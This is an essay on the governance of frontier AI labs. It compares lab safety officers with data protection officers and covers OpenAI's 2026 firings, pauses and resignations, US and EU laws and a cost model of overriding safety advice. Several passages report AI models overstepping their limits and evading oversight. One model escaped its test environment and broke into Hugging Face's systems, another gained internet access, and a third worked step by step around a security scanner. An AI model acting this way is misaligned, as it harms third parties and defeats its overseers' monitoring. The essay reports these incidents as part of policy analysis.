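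OpenAI fired safety researchers and said that "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*). It called this a "significant breach of trust" and denied that the firings were about raising safety concerns (Bot Mutiny, *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing*, 2026). The researchers say OpenAI punished them for being outspoken about safety (Huo, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026).

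The dispute centres on the researchers' contact with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the safety organisation Redwood Research. OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had turned on disappearing messages in their chats with him. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes this in its coverage of a letter to OpenAI from twenty Democratic members of the US House of Representatives. The researchers say they never gave OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company.

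OpenAI's explanation is plausible. A company whose models can find unknown security flaws has good reason to control what its staff tell outsiders. Disappearing messages make it hard to check what the researchers said, and hard for them to prove their innocence. The researchers reply that they kept to the working norms of the time, and that "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is". If the rules were unclear, management could choose when to enforce them. Ms C, the French DPO whose employer accused her of approaching a team without its manager's approval, had a similar problem.

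A DPO would have been safer in one respect, because the law lets DPOs ask the regulator for advice. Redwood Research isn't a regulator, and a DPO who discussed confidential matters with a campaign group could also get into trouble. But safety researchers often have to seek outside expertise, and OpenAI's policies evidently gave these three no protected way of doing so that both they and the company recognised.

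The prediction was wrong about how safety officers were likely to be removed. It listed reorganisations, poor appraisals, expired contracts and settlements, but not breaches of confidentiality, which may be the most convenient grounds for dismissal at a company where nearly everything is secret. The end of the Superalignment team fits the prediction about reorganisations, although both of the team's leaders had already left.

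None of the three researchers held a post like the RSO's, so their case doesn't show what would happen to an officer who refused to approve a launch. It may still affect how other staff behave. Korbak and colleagues say the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak. They would know people who feel that way, but they also have an interest in making the claim. The House Democrats asked OpenAI to promise not to fire employees who share safety information, and to say whether it had fired anyone else for raising concerns. Anthropic's policy already promises to protect staff who report violations, and bars contracts that would stop employees from publicly criticising the company's safety. Like the GDPR's ban on retaliation, such a promise won't help much if the employer can cite a different offence.

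### Conflicting duties

The prediction about conflicting duties is almost entirely borne out. An Anthropic Responsible Scaling Officer who approves a deployment and later examines whether the company followed its policy is reviewing their own decision, which a data protection officer could not do under the X-FAB test. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group consists of company leaders, some of whom may run the work they assess.

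The choice of person can add a further conflict of interest. In October 2024 Anthropic appointed Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, as RSO. A head of research who also judges the results would clearly fail the X-FAB test. A founder's shares would add a personal interest in a profitable launch.

Anthropic has rules against such conflicts for the outsiders who review its Risk Reports. The reviewing organisations, the individuals who do the review and those individuals' superiors must not have a financial interest in the company. The individuals and their superiors must also have no close personal relationships with anyone at Anthropic. The governance rules contain no such limits for the RSO, but they do require that a board member be among those who receive any employee's report about the RSO's own conduct.

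The arguments for letting a DPO hold a second post apply here too, and a founder is much harder to dismiss than a junior specialist. An officer whose signature the company needs can hardly avoid taking part in decisions. A lab could keep the founder's signature and have someone else check afterwards whether the company followed the policy. Anthropic partly does this by commissioning a yearly outside review, but the review covers only whether the company followed its procedures, not whether its decisions were right.

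Nobody can yet test whether these conflicts distort safety decisions, because the labs have too few safety officers to compare those who have a stake in a launch with those who don't.

### Influence and the pauses of 2026

The record of DPOs suggests that managers will accept most advice on safeguards but seldom postpone a project they want. OpenAI's conduct in 2026 fits the first half of this prediction better than the second.

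Two employees warned OpenAI executives, with little effect, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast for the models to ship on time, according to the House Democrats' letter, which cites the *New York Times*. Some months later, in the summer of 2026, an unreleased model escaped its test environment during internal cybersecurity tests and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

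Constantin reports that OpenAI later replayed the incident with its new monitors and said they flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. Replays overstate how well monitors work, because the designers already know what happened. But this one suggests that better monitoring, which the two employees had wanted, could have helped.

Management reacted much more strongly after the breach. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run. Axios reported that the pause would last two weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributed the slowdown to the Hugging Face incident and to preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity.

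The second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, was broader. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI now runs its frontier training without live internet access. On 29 October the House Democrats asked OpenAI to continue the pause until independent oversight existed, although OpenAI says training had resumed four weeks earlier.

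OpenAI announced both pauses as company decisions. It isn't publicly clear whether the Safety Advisory Group recommended them, the board's committee insisted on them, or executives acted on their own. No regulator appears to have ordered either one. A pause that management chooses after an embarrassing breach is poor evidence that safety officers can obtain one.

OpenAI also describes an incident in which a model designed to work for long periods, then in internal use, took a series of steps to get around a security scanner. The model openly stated this purpose to the user and in its reasoning. Each step could look acceptable on its own. OpenAI paused internal use of the model and rebuilt its safety system to monitor whole sequences of actions. A review before staff use should catch this sort of problem, but OpenAI discovered it only once staff were using the model.

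The safety assessment of Astra changed how OpenAI released the model but did not stop the release, as the DPO record would predict. On 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reported that the model had met the Critical threshold. With the right tools, it could find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The framework therefore required stronger safeguards, but OpenAI had launched the model by 11 September, less than four weeks after it first publicly tied its slowdown to the risk.

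Outright delays are harder to find. In July 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, postponed the release of a model that anyone could download, saying the company needed time for more safety tests. OpenAI released it in August.

The prediction that labs would seldom postpone anything important was therefore wrong, at least for training at OpenAI. The evidence still fits a narrower prediction, that advice alone seldom leads to a postponement. Before both training pauses, a model had already accessed systems it should not have, and Astra had crossed a threshold that OpenAI had written down in advance. The pauses also served OpenAI's own interests, since no company wants its models breaking into other firms' systems. A harder test would be whether a lab agrees to a delay that an officer requests when nothing has gone wrong and a competitor is about to launch.

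Outsiders can't measure how often management overrides safety staff. They would need a list of the staff's recommendations and what happened to each. OpenAI could produce one from the decisions its board committee oversees, and Anthropic could do so from the comments it attaches to each Risk Report. Outsiders also can't tell how many delays safety staff have won privately, as with DPOs.

### Departures

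Labs seem to produce more public resignations than organisations with DPOs. Robinson left OpenAI after three and a half years and published an essay in *The Atlantic* on 3 October 2026 calling the company's culture "broken". Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his main argument that OpenAI works by trial and error, fixing problems as it finds them. He wrote that this approach "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable. He wants AI companies to work with the rigour of a nuclear plant.

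OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. The pauses and the new reviews partly support this, but most of these measures came after failures, which is how Robinson says the company works. He reportedly criticized the company's culture, not a missing rule or a particular override, so his resignation doesn't show that management rejected his advice on any of the 12 launches.

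Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September with a warning that AI could cause human extinction. He said that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026). On 8 October, in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio urged safety-minded staff to quit.

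It is hard to say whether resigning does more good than staying. A resignation can get attention that a memo can't, as when Twitter's DPO left and the Irish regulator asked for a meeting within days. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) includes resignations and warnings from former researchers, alongside the security incidents, among the reasons for OpenAI's more cautious stance in September. But the EDPS learned about Europol's unlawful database because a DPO had stayed and written a note. If the people most likely to object all leave, the remaining staff may be easier for a lab to manage, and outsiders will have fewer people to tell them where to look.

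### What makes labs different from DPOs' employers

Safety researchers are harder to replace than most DPOs. An organisation can hire an outside firm as its DPO within days, as Leistritz said it had done. Robinson described himself as "among the longest-tenured employees" at OpenAI after three and a half years, so a lab that drives out experienced people quickly loses what they know.

Lab staff can also act together, whereas many DPOs work alone. Korbak and colleagues report that 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier. They credit Wang with coining "pacing" in this sense, and OpenAI later used the word in the title of its August announcement. The shared word only hints that the petition influenced the company, but DPOs have no comparable example. Still, a petition is better suited to a general demand to slow down than to a dispute over one set of test results, which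 few employees may see.

Leaders of AI companies say they share the safety officer's worries. Altman told staff in September 2026 that OpenAI might seek a voluntary pause with rival labs. Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even where its policy doesn't require it. An officer can quote such statements back at management. But both companies stress that the risk depends on what competitors do, so a chief executive can agree with the officer that a model is dangerous and still decide to release it. A DPO's manager can less easily use competitors to justify going ahead, because a competitor's breach of the GDPR doesn't excuse the company's own.

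Safety standards are much less settled than data protection law, which is itself vague in places. Anthropic admits that it can't yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, and that companies may disagree widely about what counts as a good risk assessment. The Future of Life Institute wants Anthropic to replace qualitative thresholds with numerical ones tied to risk.

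One of Anthropic's thresholds is fairly precise. The company treats AI research as automated if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress reaches twice its previous pace and the models' own work is the probable cause. But the officer still has to estimate what the models "could" do, and to separate their contribution from that of extra staff and computing power. Employees who want a launch can dispute such an estimate. On this evidence, an officer at a lab will usually have a weaker written rule to rely on than a Qualified Person, who judges a batch of medicine against limits set in its product licence.

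Releases also follow each other quickly. Frontex's DPO had about eleven weeks between her first opinion and the board's adoption of the rules. An officer with doubts about Astra had less than four weeks between OpenAI's announcement that it might be critically dangerous and its launch. Anthropic doesn't tie its Risk Reports to launches, although it must publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. A report every three to six months can show the board a pattern, but may come too late to affect a particular decision.

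Finally, few outsiders can check an officer's objection. Anthropic says there are "no well-established organizations or procedures" for reviewing reports like its own. It requires an outside review only if the Trust asks for one, or if a model reaches the threshold for automated research and the published report leaves out important information. In November 2026, OpenAI began a pilot that places assessors from four organisations inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names them as Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, and includes rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication.

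Such assessors could help a safety officer a lot, because they may see the same evidence as the officer and don't depend on the same manager for promotion. They could also provide the outside expertise that Korbak, Wang and Balesni say they needed, through a channel the company has approved. But they work at OpenAI's invitation and, unlike a supervisory authority, have no legal power to order a stop.

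## What would it cost a lab to override its safety officer?

In the United States, a frontier lab that overrides its safety officer often faces no fine, and otherwise risks one of a few million dollars. California and New York don't require labs to have a safety officer, so an override normally breaks their laws only if the lab's own published rules forbid it. As of early December 2026, Congress was considering heavier penalties than the states' but had not passed any. The EU can fine a lab up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and can make it withdraw a model. The GDPR's maximum fine for breaking its rules on data protection officers is lower, at €10 million or 2%.

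### California's SB 53

SB 53 has applied since January 2026. Its main duties fall on companies that train the largest models and earn more than $500 million a year. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 53* requires them to publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes, among other things, their internal governance and how they review risks before deploying a model or using it extensively in-house. A lab can give this review to an officer with a veto, to a committee or to the chief executive alone. The law doesn't guarantee the reviewer any staff, time or computing power.

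A lab must follow its own framework. If the framework requires the safety officer's approval for every launch, launching without that approval is a violation. If the framework lets management reject the officer's advice, as at OpenAI, the override is lawful. Labs therefore have a reason to promise their officers less authority. They can also weaken the framework later, as long as they publish the change and a justification within 30 days. It is unclear whether a promise in a separate voluntary policy would also be binding.

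SB 53 doesn't require labs to record or report overrides. A lab must publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a model, but it can leave out that its officer disagreed. The law does prohibit materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith. A written objection from the officer would make it harder for the lab to claim good faith.

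Labs must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from internal use of their models, by default every three months. The office can't fine a lab or stop a model. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for a penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation.

### California's protection for whistleblowers

SB 53 protects against retaliation more strongly than the GDPR does. The act, as passed, covers employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, which would normally include a safety officer. An employee who sues has to show that a protected report contributed to the employer's action against them. The employer must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have taken the same action without the report. A DPO who relies on the GDPR alone has to show that the employer's stated reason was a pretext,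 which is much harder.

A court can also grant temporary relief while the case continues, and must consider whether the employer's action would frighten other staff into silence. Such relief could help an officer much sooner than the German courts helped LH, who waited four years for a final ruling.

The protection covers a report only if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the lab has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The risk from a model that gives dangerous medical advice would usually fall outside this definition, even if an officer objected to it.

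The employee must also report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior or a colleague with authority to investigate. Outside researchers are not on the list, so the three researchers OpenAI dismissed could not rely on this section to protect their contact with Ryan Greenblatt. But if they had also warned their managers of a danger that met the legal test, and could show that the warnings contributed to their dismissal, OpenAI would have to prove that it would have fired them anyway for how they handled sensitive information.

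Large labs must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and share the reports with directors at least once a quarter, except with any director a report accuses. From 2027, the Attorney General must publish anonymised information each year about the employee reports the office has reviewed. This could become the first official evidence of how often safety staff turn to a regulator, although it won't cover staff who stayed silent.

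### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act in March (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The act copies most of SB 53's rules on frameworks and transparency (New York State Senate, 2026). Like SB 53, it doesn't require a safety officer or a record of overrides.

New York's RAISE Act protects a safety officer less than SB 53 does. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version dropped the whistleblower protections and outside audits that earlier drafts included, so a safety officer in New York would have to rely on general employment law. Each large lab must give the state three contacts for official inquiries. Their role resembles one of a DPO's tasks, but the act doesn't make them independent of management.

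Under New York's RAISE Act, the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The original limits were $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

New York may be better placed than California to learn of problems. Labs there must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will receive and review the reports, though the power to sue a lab that fails to report belongs to the Attorney General. The office can also add reporting requirements by regulation, so it could perhaps make labs disclose each launch that went ahead against their safety officer's advice.

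### The EU's AI Act and Code of Practice

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", but not to appoint a safety officer. Developers can show that they comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of 2025, but signing it is voluntary, and Meta declined to do so.

The Code's Safety and Security chapter comes closest to describing a protected post. Under the chapter, companies should divide responsibility for risk between the board, executives, operational teams and, where they exist, internal or external auditors. One way to meet this commitment is to have an executive, such as a chief risk officer, who supports and monitors risk management and doesn't also run research or product development. A chief scientist who served as safety officer would not fit this description. Companies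 should also give the people with these responsibilities suitable staff, money, information and computing power, though the chapter, like the GDPR, contains no figures.

Signatories also have to explain to the European Commission's AI Office why they consider a model's risks acceptable and how they decided to proceed. A lab could probably do this without mentioning that its safety officer objected. But the AI Office can ask for more documents, and it would be hard to describe a disputed launch honestly without mentioning the objection.

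Under the Code, a healthy risk culture includes a policy of not retaliating against staff who report systemic risks to the authorities. The EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and it requires an employer that acts against a whistleblower to prove that it had another justification. However, the directive probably gives little help to employees in the United States, where most frontier labs have most of their safety staff.

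The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for these models since August 2026. It can fine a company, ask it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine it if it refuses. These powers make the Commission the closest equivalent to a GDPR supervisory authority, though they may not cover a model used only by the lab's own staff.

### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the main federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July 2026. It was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the eleven had reached the House floor by mid-September.

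The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) relies more on outside reviewers than on an internal officer. It would require large labs to pay for a yearly independent audit, which would assess how the lab designates and empowers the senior staff who carry out its framework. If a lab's safety officer were powerless, the auditors might report this, and the lab would have to publish the report, possibly with redactions. But the bill wouldn't protect the officer from dismissal.

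The largest labs would also need a licensed "independent verification organization" with access to unredacted records and to staff. At least every six months, the verifier would send its findings and recommended corrections to the government and the lab at the same time. The lab would have 14 days to describe in writing what it had done or planned to do, and the verifier would then give an opinion on whether that was enough. This resembles the written reasons the Working Party wanted from controllers who override their DPO, but it applies only to the verifier's advice, so a safety officer's objection would matter mainly because the verifier might find it.

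If the verifier concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. The lab could ask for a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. The maximum fine would be $10 million per violation per day for defying an order and $1 million a day for most other violations.

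The bill would also displace closely related state laws. The summary lists SB 53 and the RAISE Act as targets and mentions no whistleblower protections in the bill itself. *US Federal* (Samp, Tobey and colleagues) reports that an earlier, wider draft included them. California's ban on retaliation might survive, because the bill targets state rules on transparency, auditing and incident reporting. But the ban partly protects people who report violations of SB 53, and there would be fewer violations to report if Congress overrode most of that law.

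The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* described industry critics' objections to the audits in the earlier draft and to the amount of data that labs would have to share. The standard is also a problem because verifiers would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which leaves much more room for argument than the limits on a batch of medicine.

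### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October 2026 *Politico* published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Anthropic had supported SB 53, according to the California Assembly, but critics thought the new draft would make it harder to stop a dangerous model.

Under the draft, the Commerce Department could block a model only by persuading a federal court. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, meet the same thresholds as in California (50 people or $1 billion), and come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. No other agency could suspend a model.

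Hashim (2026) adds in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the court would not have to defer to Commerce or outside evaluators. It would have to consider the harm a blocking order could do to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft doesn't require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

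Suppose a safety officer tells an evaluator on a Friday that a model due for release on Monday could help people make a bioweapon. The evaluator would have up to 72 hours to inform Commerce, which would then have to prepare and win a case. The model might be public by then. Under the FRONTIER Act, the evaluator could also take 72 hours, but the Secretary could then act immediately and defend the decision afterwards.

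The evaluators could certify their own qualifications without a government licence. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI warned that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audits. Both bills would override state laws on frontier AI. According to Hashim, Anthropic's bill would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model on catastrophic-risk grounds, and would not let the Commerce Department later set standards for evaluators or safe models.

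There is a serious argument for involving a court, because a government could use a power to halt AI models against a company it dislikes. Hashim writes that the executive branch has already targeted Anthropic. But the FRONTIER Act's time limits, hearing and court review address this danger without delaying the order, which seems a better compromise when the risk is imminent. Hashim also credits Anthropic's draft with better provisions on security, escaped models and automated AI research. Anthropic has said its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that it will revise it.

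The table compares these rules with those for DPOs.

| | Safety post and resources | Ban on retaliation | Record of an override | Who can act | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | DPO often compulsory, with necessary resources | Yes | Recommended | Supervisory authority | €10 million or 2% of turnover |
| SB 53 | Not required | Yes, for certain reports | Not required | Attorney General | $1 million per violation |
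| RAISE Act, from 2027 | Not required | None of its own | Not required | Attorney General, new state office | $1 million, then $3 million |
| AI Act and Code | Senior risk executive and resources suggested by the Code | Yes | Code asks how the lab decided to proceed | European Commission | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| FRONTIER Act, a bill | Not required, but auditors assess senior staff's powers | None in the summary | Only for a verifier's advice | Commerce, federal and state attorneys general | $1 million a day, or $10 million for defying a stop order |

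### When does an override pay?

A simple model shows how much these differences could matter. It is only an illustration, and the inputs are invented. Suppose a safety officer advises against a launch. Let B be the lab's gain from launching on schedule, p the chance that an authority learns of the override and acts, and L the lab's loss if it does. Overriding the officer pays when

B > p × L

Suppose a lab with annual turnover of $20 billion would gain $50 million by launching on time. Under SB 53, one violation costs at most $1 million, so the lab would be at least $49 million better off by launching, even if the Attorney General were certain to act. Under the AI Act, the maximum fine is 3% of turnover, or $600 million. If the lab expected the maximum fine, overriding its safety officer would lose money on average once the chance of enforcement exceeded about 8% ($50 million divided by $600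 million).

| Rule | Largest loss for this lab | Override stops paying when p exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | Never |
| RAISE Act, one later violation | $3 million | Never |
| FRONTIER Act, a violation lasting 90 days | $90 million | 56% |
| GDPR rules on DPOs | $400 million | 12.5% |
| AI Act | $600 million | 8.3% |

New York's original maximum penalty of $30 million would not have canceled out the gain either. A state could find several violations in one launch, but California would have to impose its maximum penalty for more than 50 violations to cancel out the gain.

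The table assumes that the override breaks the law and that the authority imposes the maximum fine. Both assumptions make the rules look tougher than they are. Belgium's fine on Proximus, for example, was only about 0.06% of the maximum. The same percentage of the AI Act's maximum would cost this lab less than $400,000. A high maximum does little to deter companies that expect the regulator to stay far below it.

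The gain from overriding the officer could also be much larger than $50 million, which is less than one day's revenue for a lab with $20 billion in annual turnover. If a delay would cost that lab $500 million, even the full AI Act fine of $600 million would deter it only if the chance of enforcement were above 83%. If the delay would cost more than $600 million, the fine would not deter it even if enforcement were certain.

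### Raising the chance of enforcement or the size of the loss

To fine a lab, an authority has to learn of the override, find a violation and decide to act. Suppose the chances of these steps are 30%, 50% and 50%. The combined chance is then 7.5%, so the expected AI Act fine is $45 million and the lab comes out slightly ahead by overriding. If the lab had to report every override, the chance that the authority learns of it might rise to 60%. That would raise the combined chance to 15% and the expected fine to $90 million, and the lab would do better to wait.

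Several protections work mainly by raising p. They include a direct line to the regulator, written reasons for overrides, outside verifiers with access to the officer's files, and a ban on retaliation that makes the officer more willing to report. A precise written limit helps too, because it makes a violation easier to prove. Protection against dismissal adds little if the officer has nobody outside the company to tell, or if the regulator has no power to act.

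Turnover-based fines and daily penalties raise the loss, L. Personal liability would too, and it would put part of the loss on the managers who made the decision. A written objection can raise the expected penalty, since it gives the authority evidence and makes it harder for the lab to claim that it didn't know. SB 53 allows larger penalties for more severe violations, but its $1 million cap leaves little room to increase them.

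A lab has a financial reason to listen to its safety officer only if L and p are both high enough. If L is $1 million, even perfect detection doesn't give the lab that reason, and neither does an L of $600 million if p is close to zero. noyb's respondents ranked a fine on their own company as the strongest motive to comply, but the record of DPOs suggests that most violations never lead to a fine.

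### Why a stop order works differently

No fine in the table would deter a lab that stood to gain $5 billion, because the lab could pay the fine and still profit from the launch. If the authority stops the launch in advance, however, the lab loses all of B, whether B is $50 million or $5 billion.

A stop order discourages attempts less than a fine does. Suppose the authority has a 50% chance of blocking the launch and doesn't fine the lab if it does. The lab still gains $25 million on average by trying, so a lab that thinks only about money would override its officer. But the authority would block half of these launches, and if the aim is to prevent a catastrophe, that matters more than punishing the lab afterwards.

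The order also needs a penalty for defying it. The FRONTIER Act's penalty of $10 million a day would cancel out a $50 million gain after five days of defiance. An authority would quickly notice a public product that was still running, but it might not notice a model that only the lab's staff used.

Timing matters more for an order than for a fine. Frontex suspended new rules within eight weeks of its regulator's criticism, but Europol's regulator was unwilling to switch off a system that Europol already depended on. Once a lab has published a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), other people can keep their copies whatever the authority orders.

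### What the model leaves out

A lab that overrides its officer can damage its reputation and lose staff. If the launch drives away ten researchers and replacing each costs $5 million in money and lost time, the loss cancels the $50 million gain. Customers and investors may also leave after an accident, and victims may sue. The officer may also be right, in which case waiting could save the lab from a costly failure. OpenAI paused important training in 2026, although no fine appears to have forced it to.

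These omissions mostly make an override look more attractive in the model than it would be in reality, but other omissions make it look less attractive. The managers who decide may receive a bonus for the launch, while shareholders pay any fine years later. The managers may also fear losing customers permanently to a competitor's launch, or doubt that anyone could trace an accident to their decision.

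The model also assumes that managers obey the law only when doing so is profitable. Many companies comply with rules that regulators rarely enforce. At those companies, a clear legal duty to record overrides could be useful even with a small penalty, because staff would know what they are entitled to demand.

### Proposals for an internal audit function

In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2024), AI governance researcher Jonas Schuett proposed internal audit as another way to make overrides harder to hide. Internal auditors are organisationally independent of senior management. They check whether a company's risk management works and report to the board, usually through its audit committee.

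Schuett's proposal draws on the "three lines" model, which many banks use. The teams that build and sell a product manage its risks, a separate risk team advises those teams and checks their work, and internal audit checks whether this arrangement works. At a lab, the safety officer would usually be in the risk team. If the chief executive overrode the officer, the auditors could check whether the lab had followed its framework, whether the officer had seen all the evidence and whether the board knew about the objection. Schuett also suggests that whistleblowers could go to the auditors.

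This would address several of the problems DPOs face. It would give the officer a way around a hostile manager and have past decisions reviewed by someone who took no part in them. The Code of Practice already lists internal audit as a possible source of assurance but doesn't require it.

Schuett acknowledges that an audit function adds friction, that senior management can capture it, and that its value depends on the people in it. Capture is probably the most serious problem. Management controls much of the information that auditors see, and Boeing's delegates show how an employer can pressure staff who are formally independent. A lab would also need auditors who understand frontier models well enough to question its best researchers, and it may prefer to employ such people as researchers.

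An audit also tends to examine procedures, so it could find that a lab properly consulted its officer, recorded the objection and informed the board before launching a dangerous model. The audit would often come after the launch. If only the board receives the result, the audit does little to make a regulator more likely to act. A duty to send the regulator any finding about an overridden safety objection would change that, but it might make managers more guarded with the auditors.
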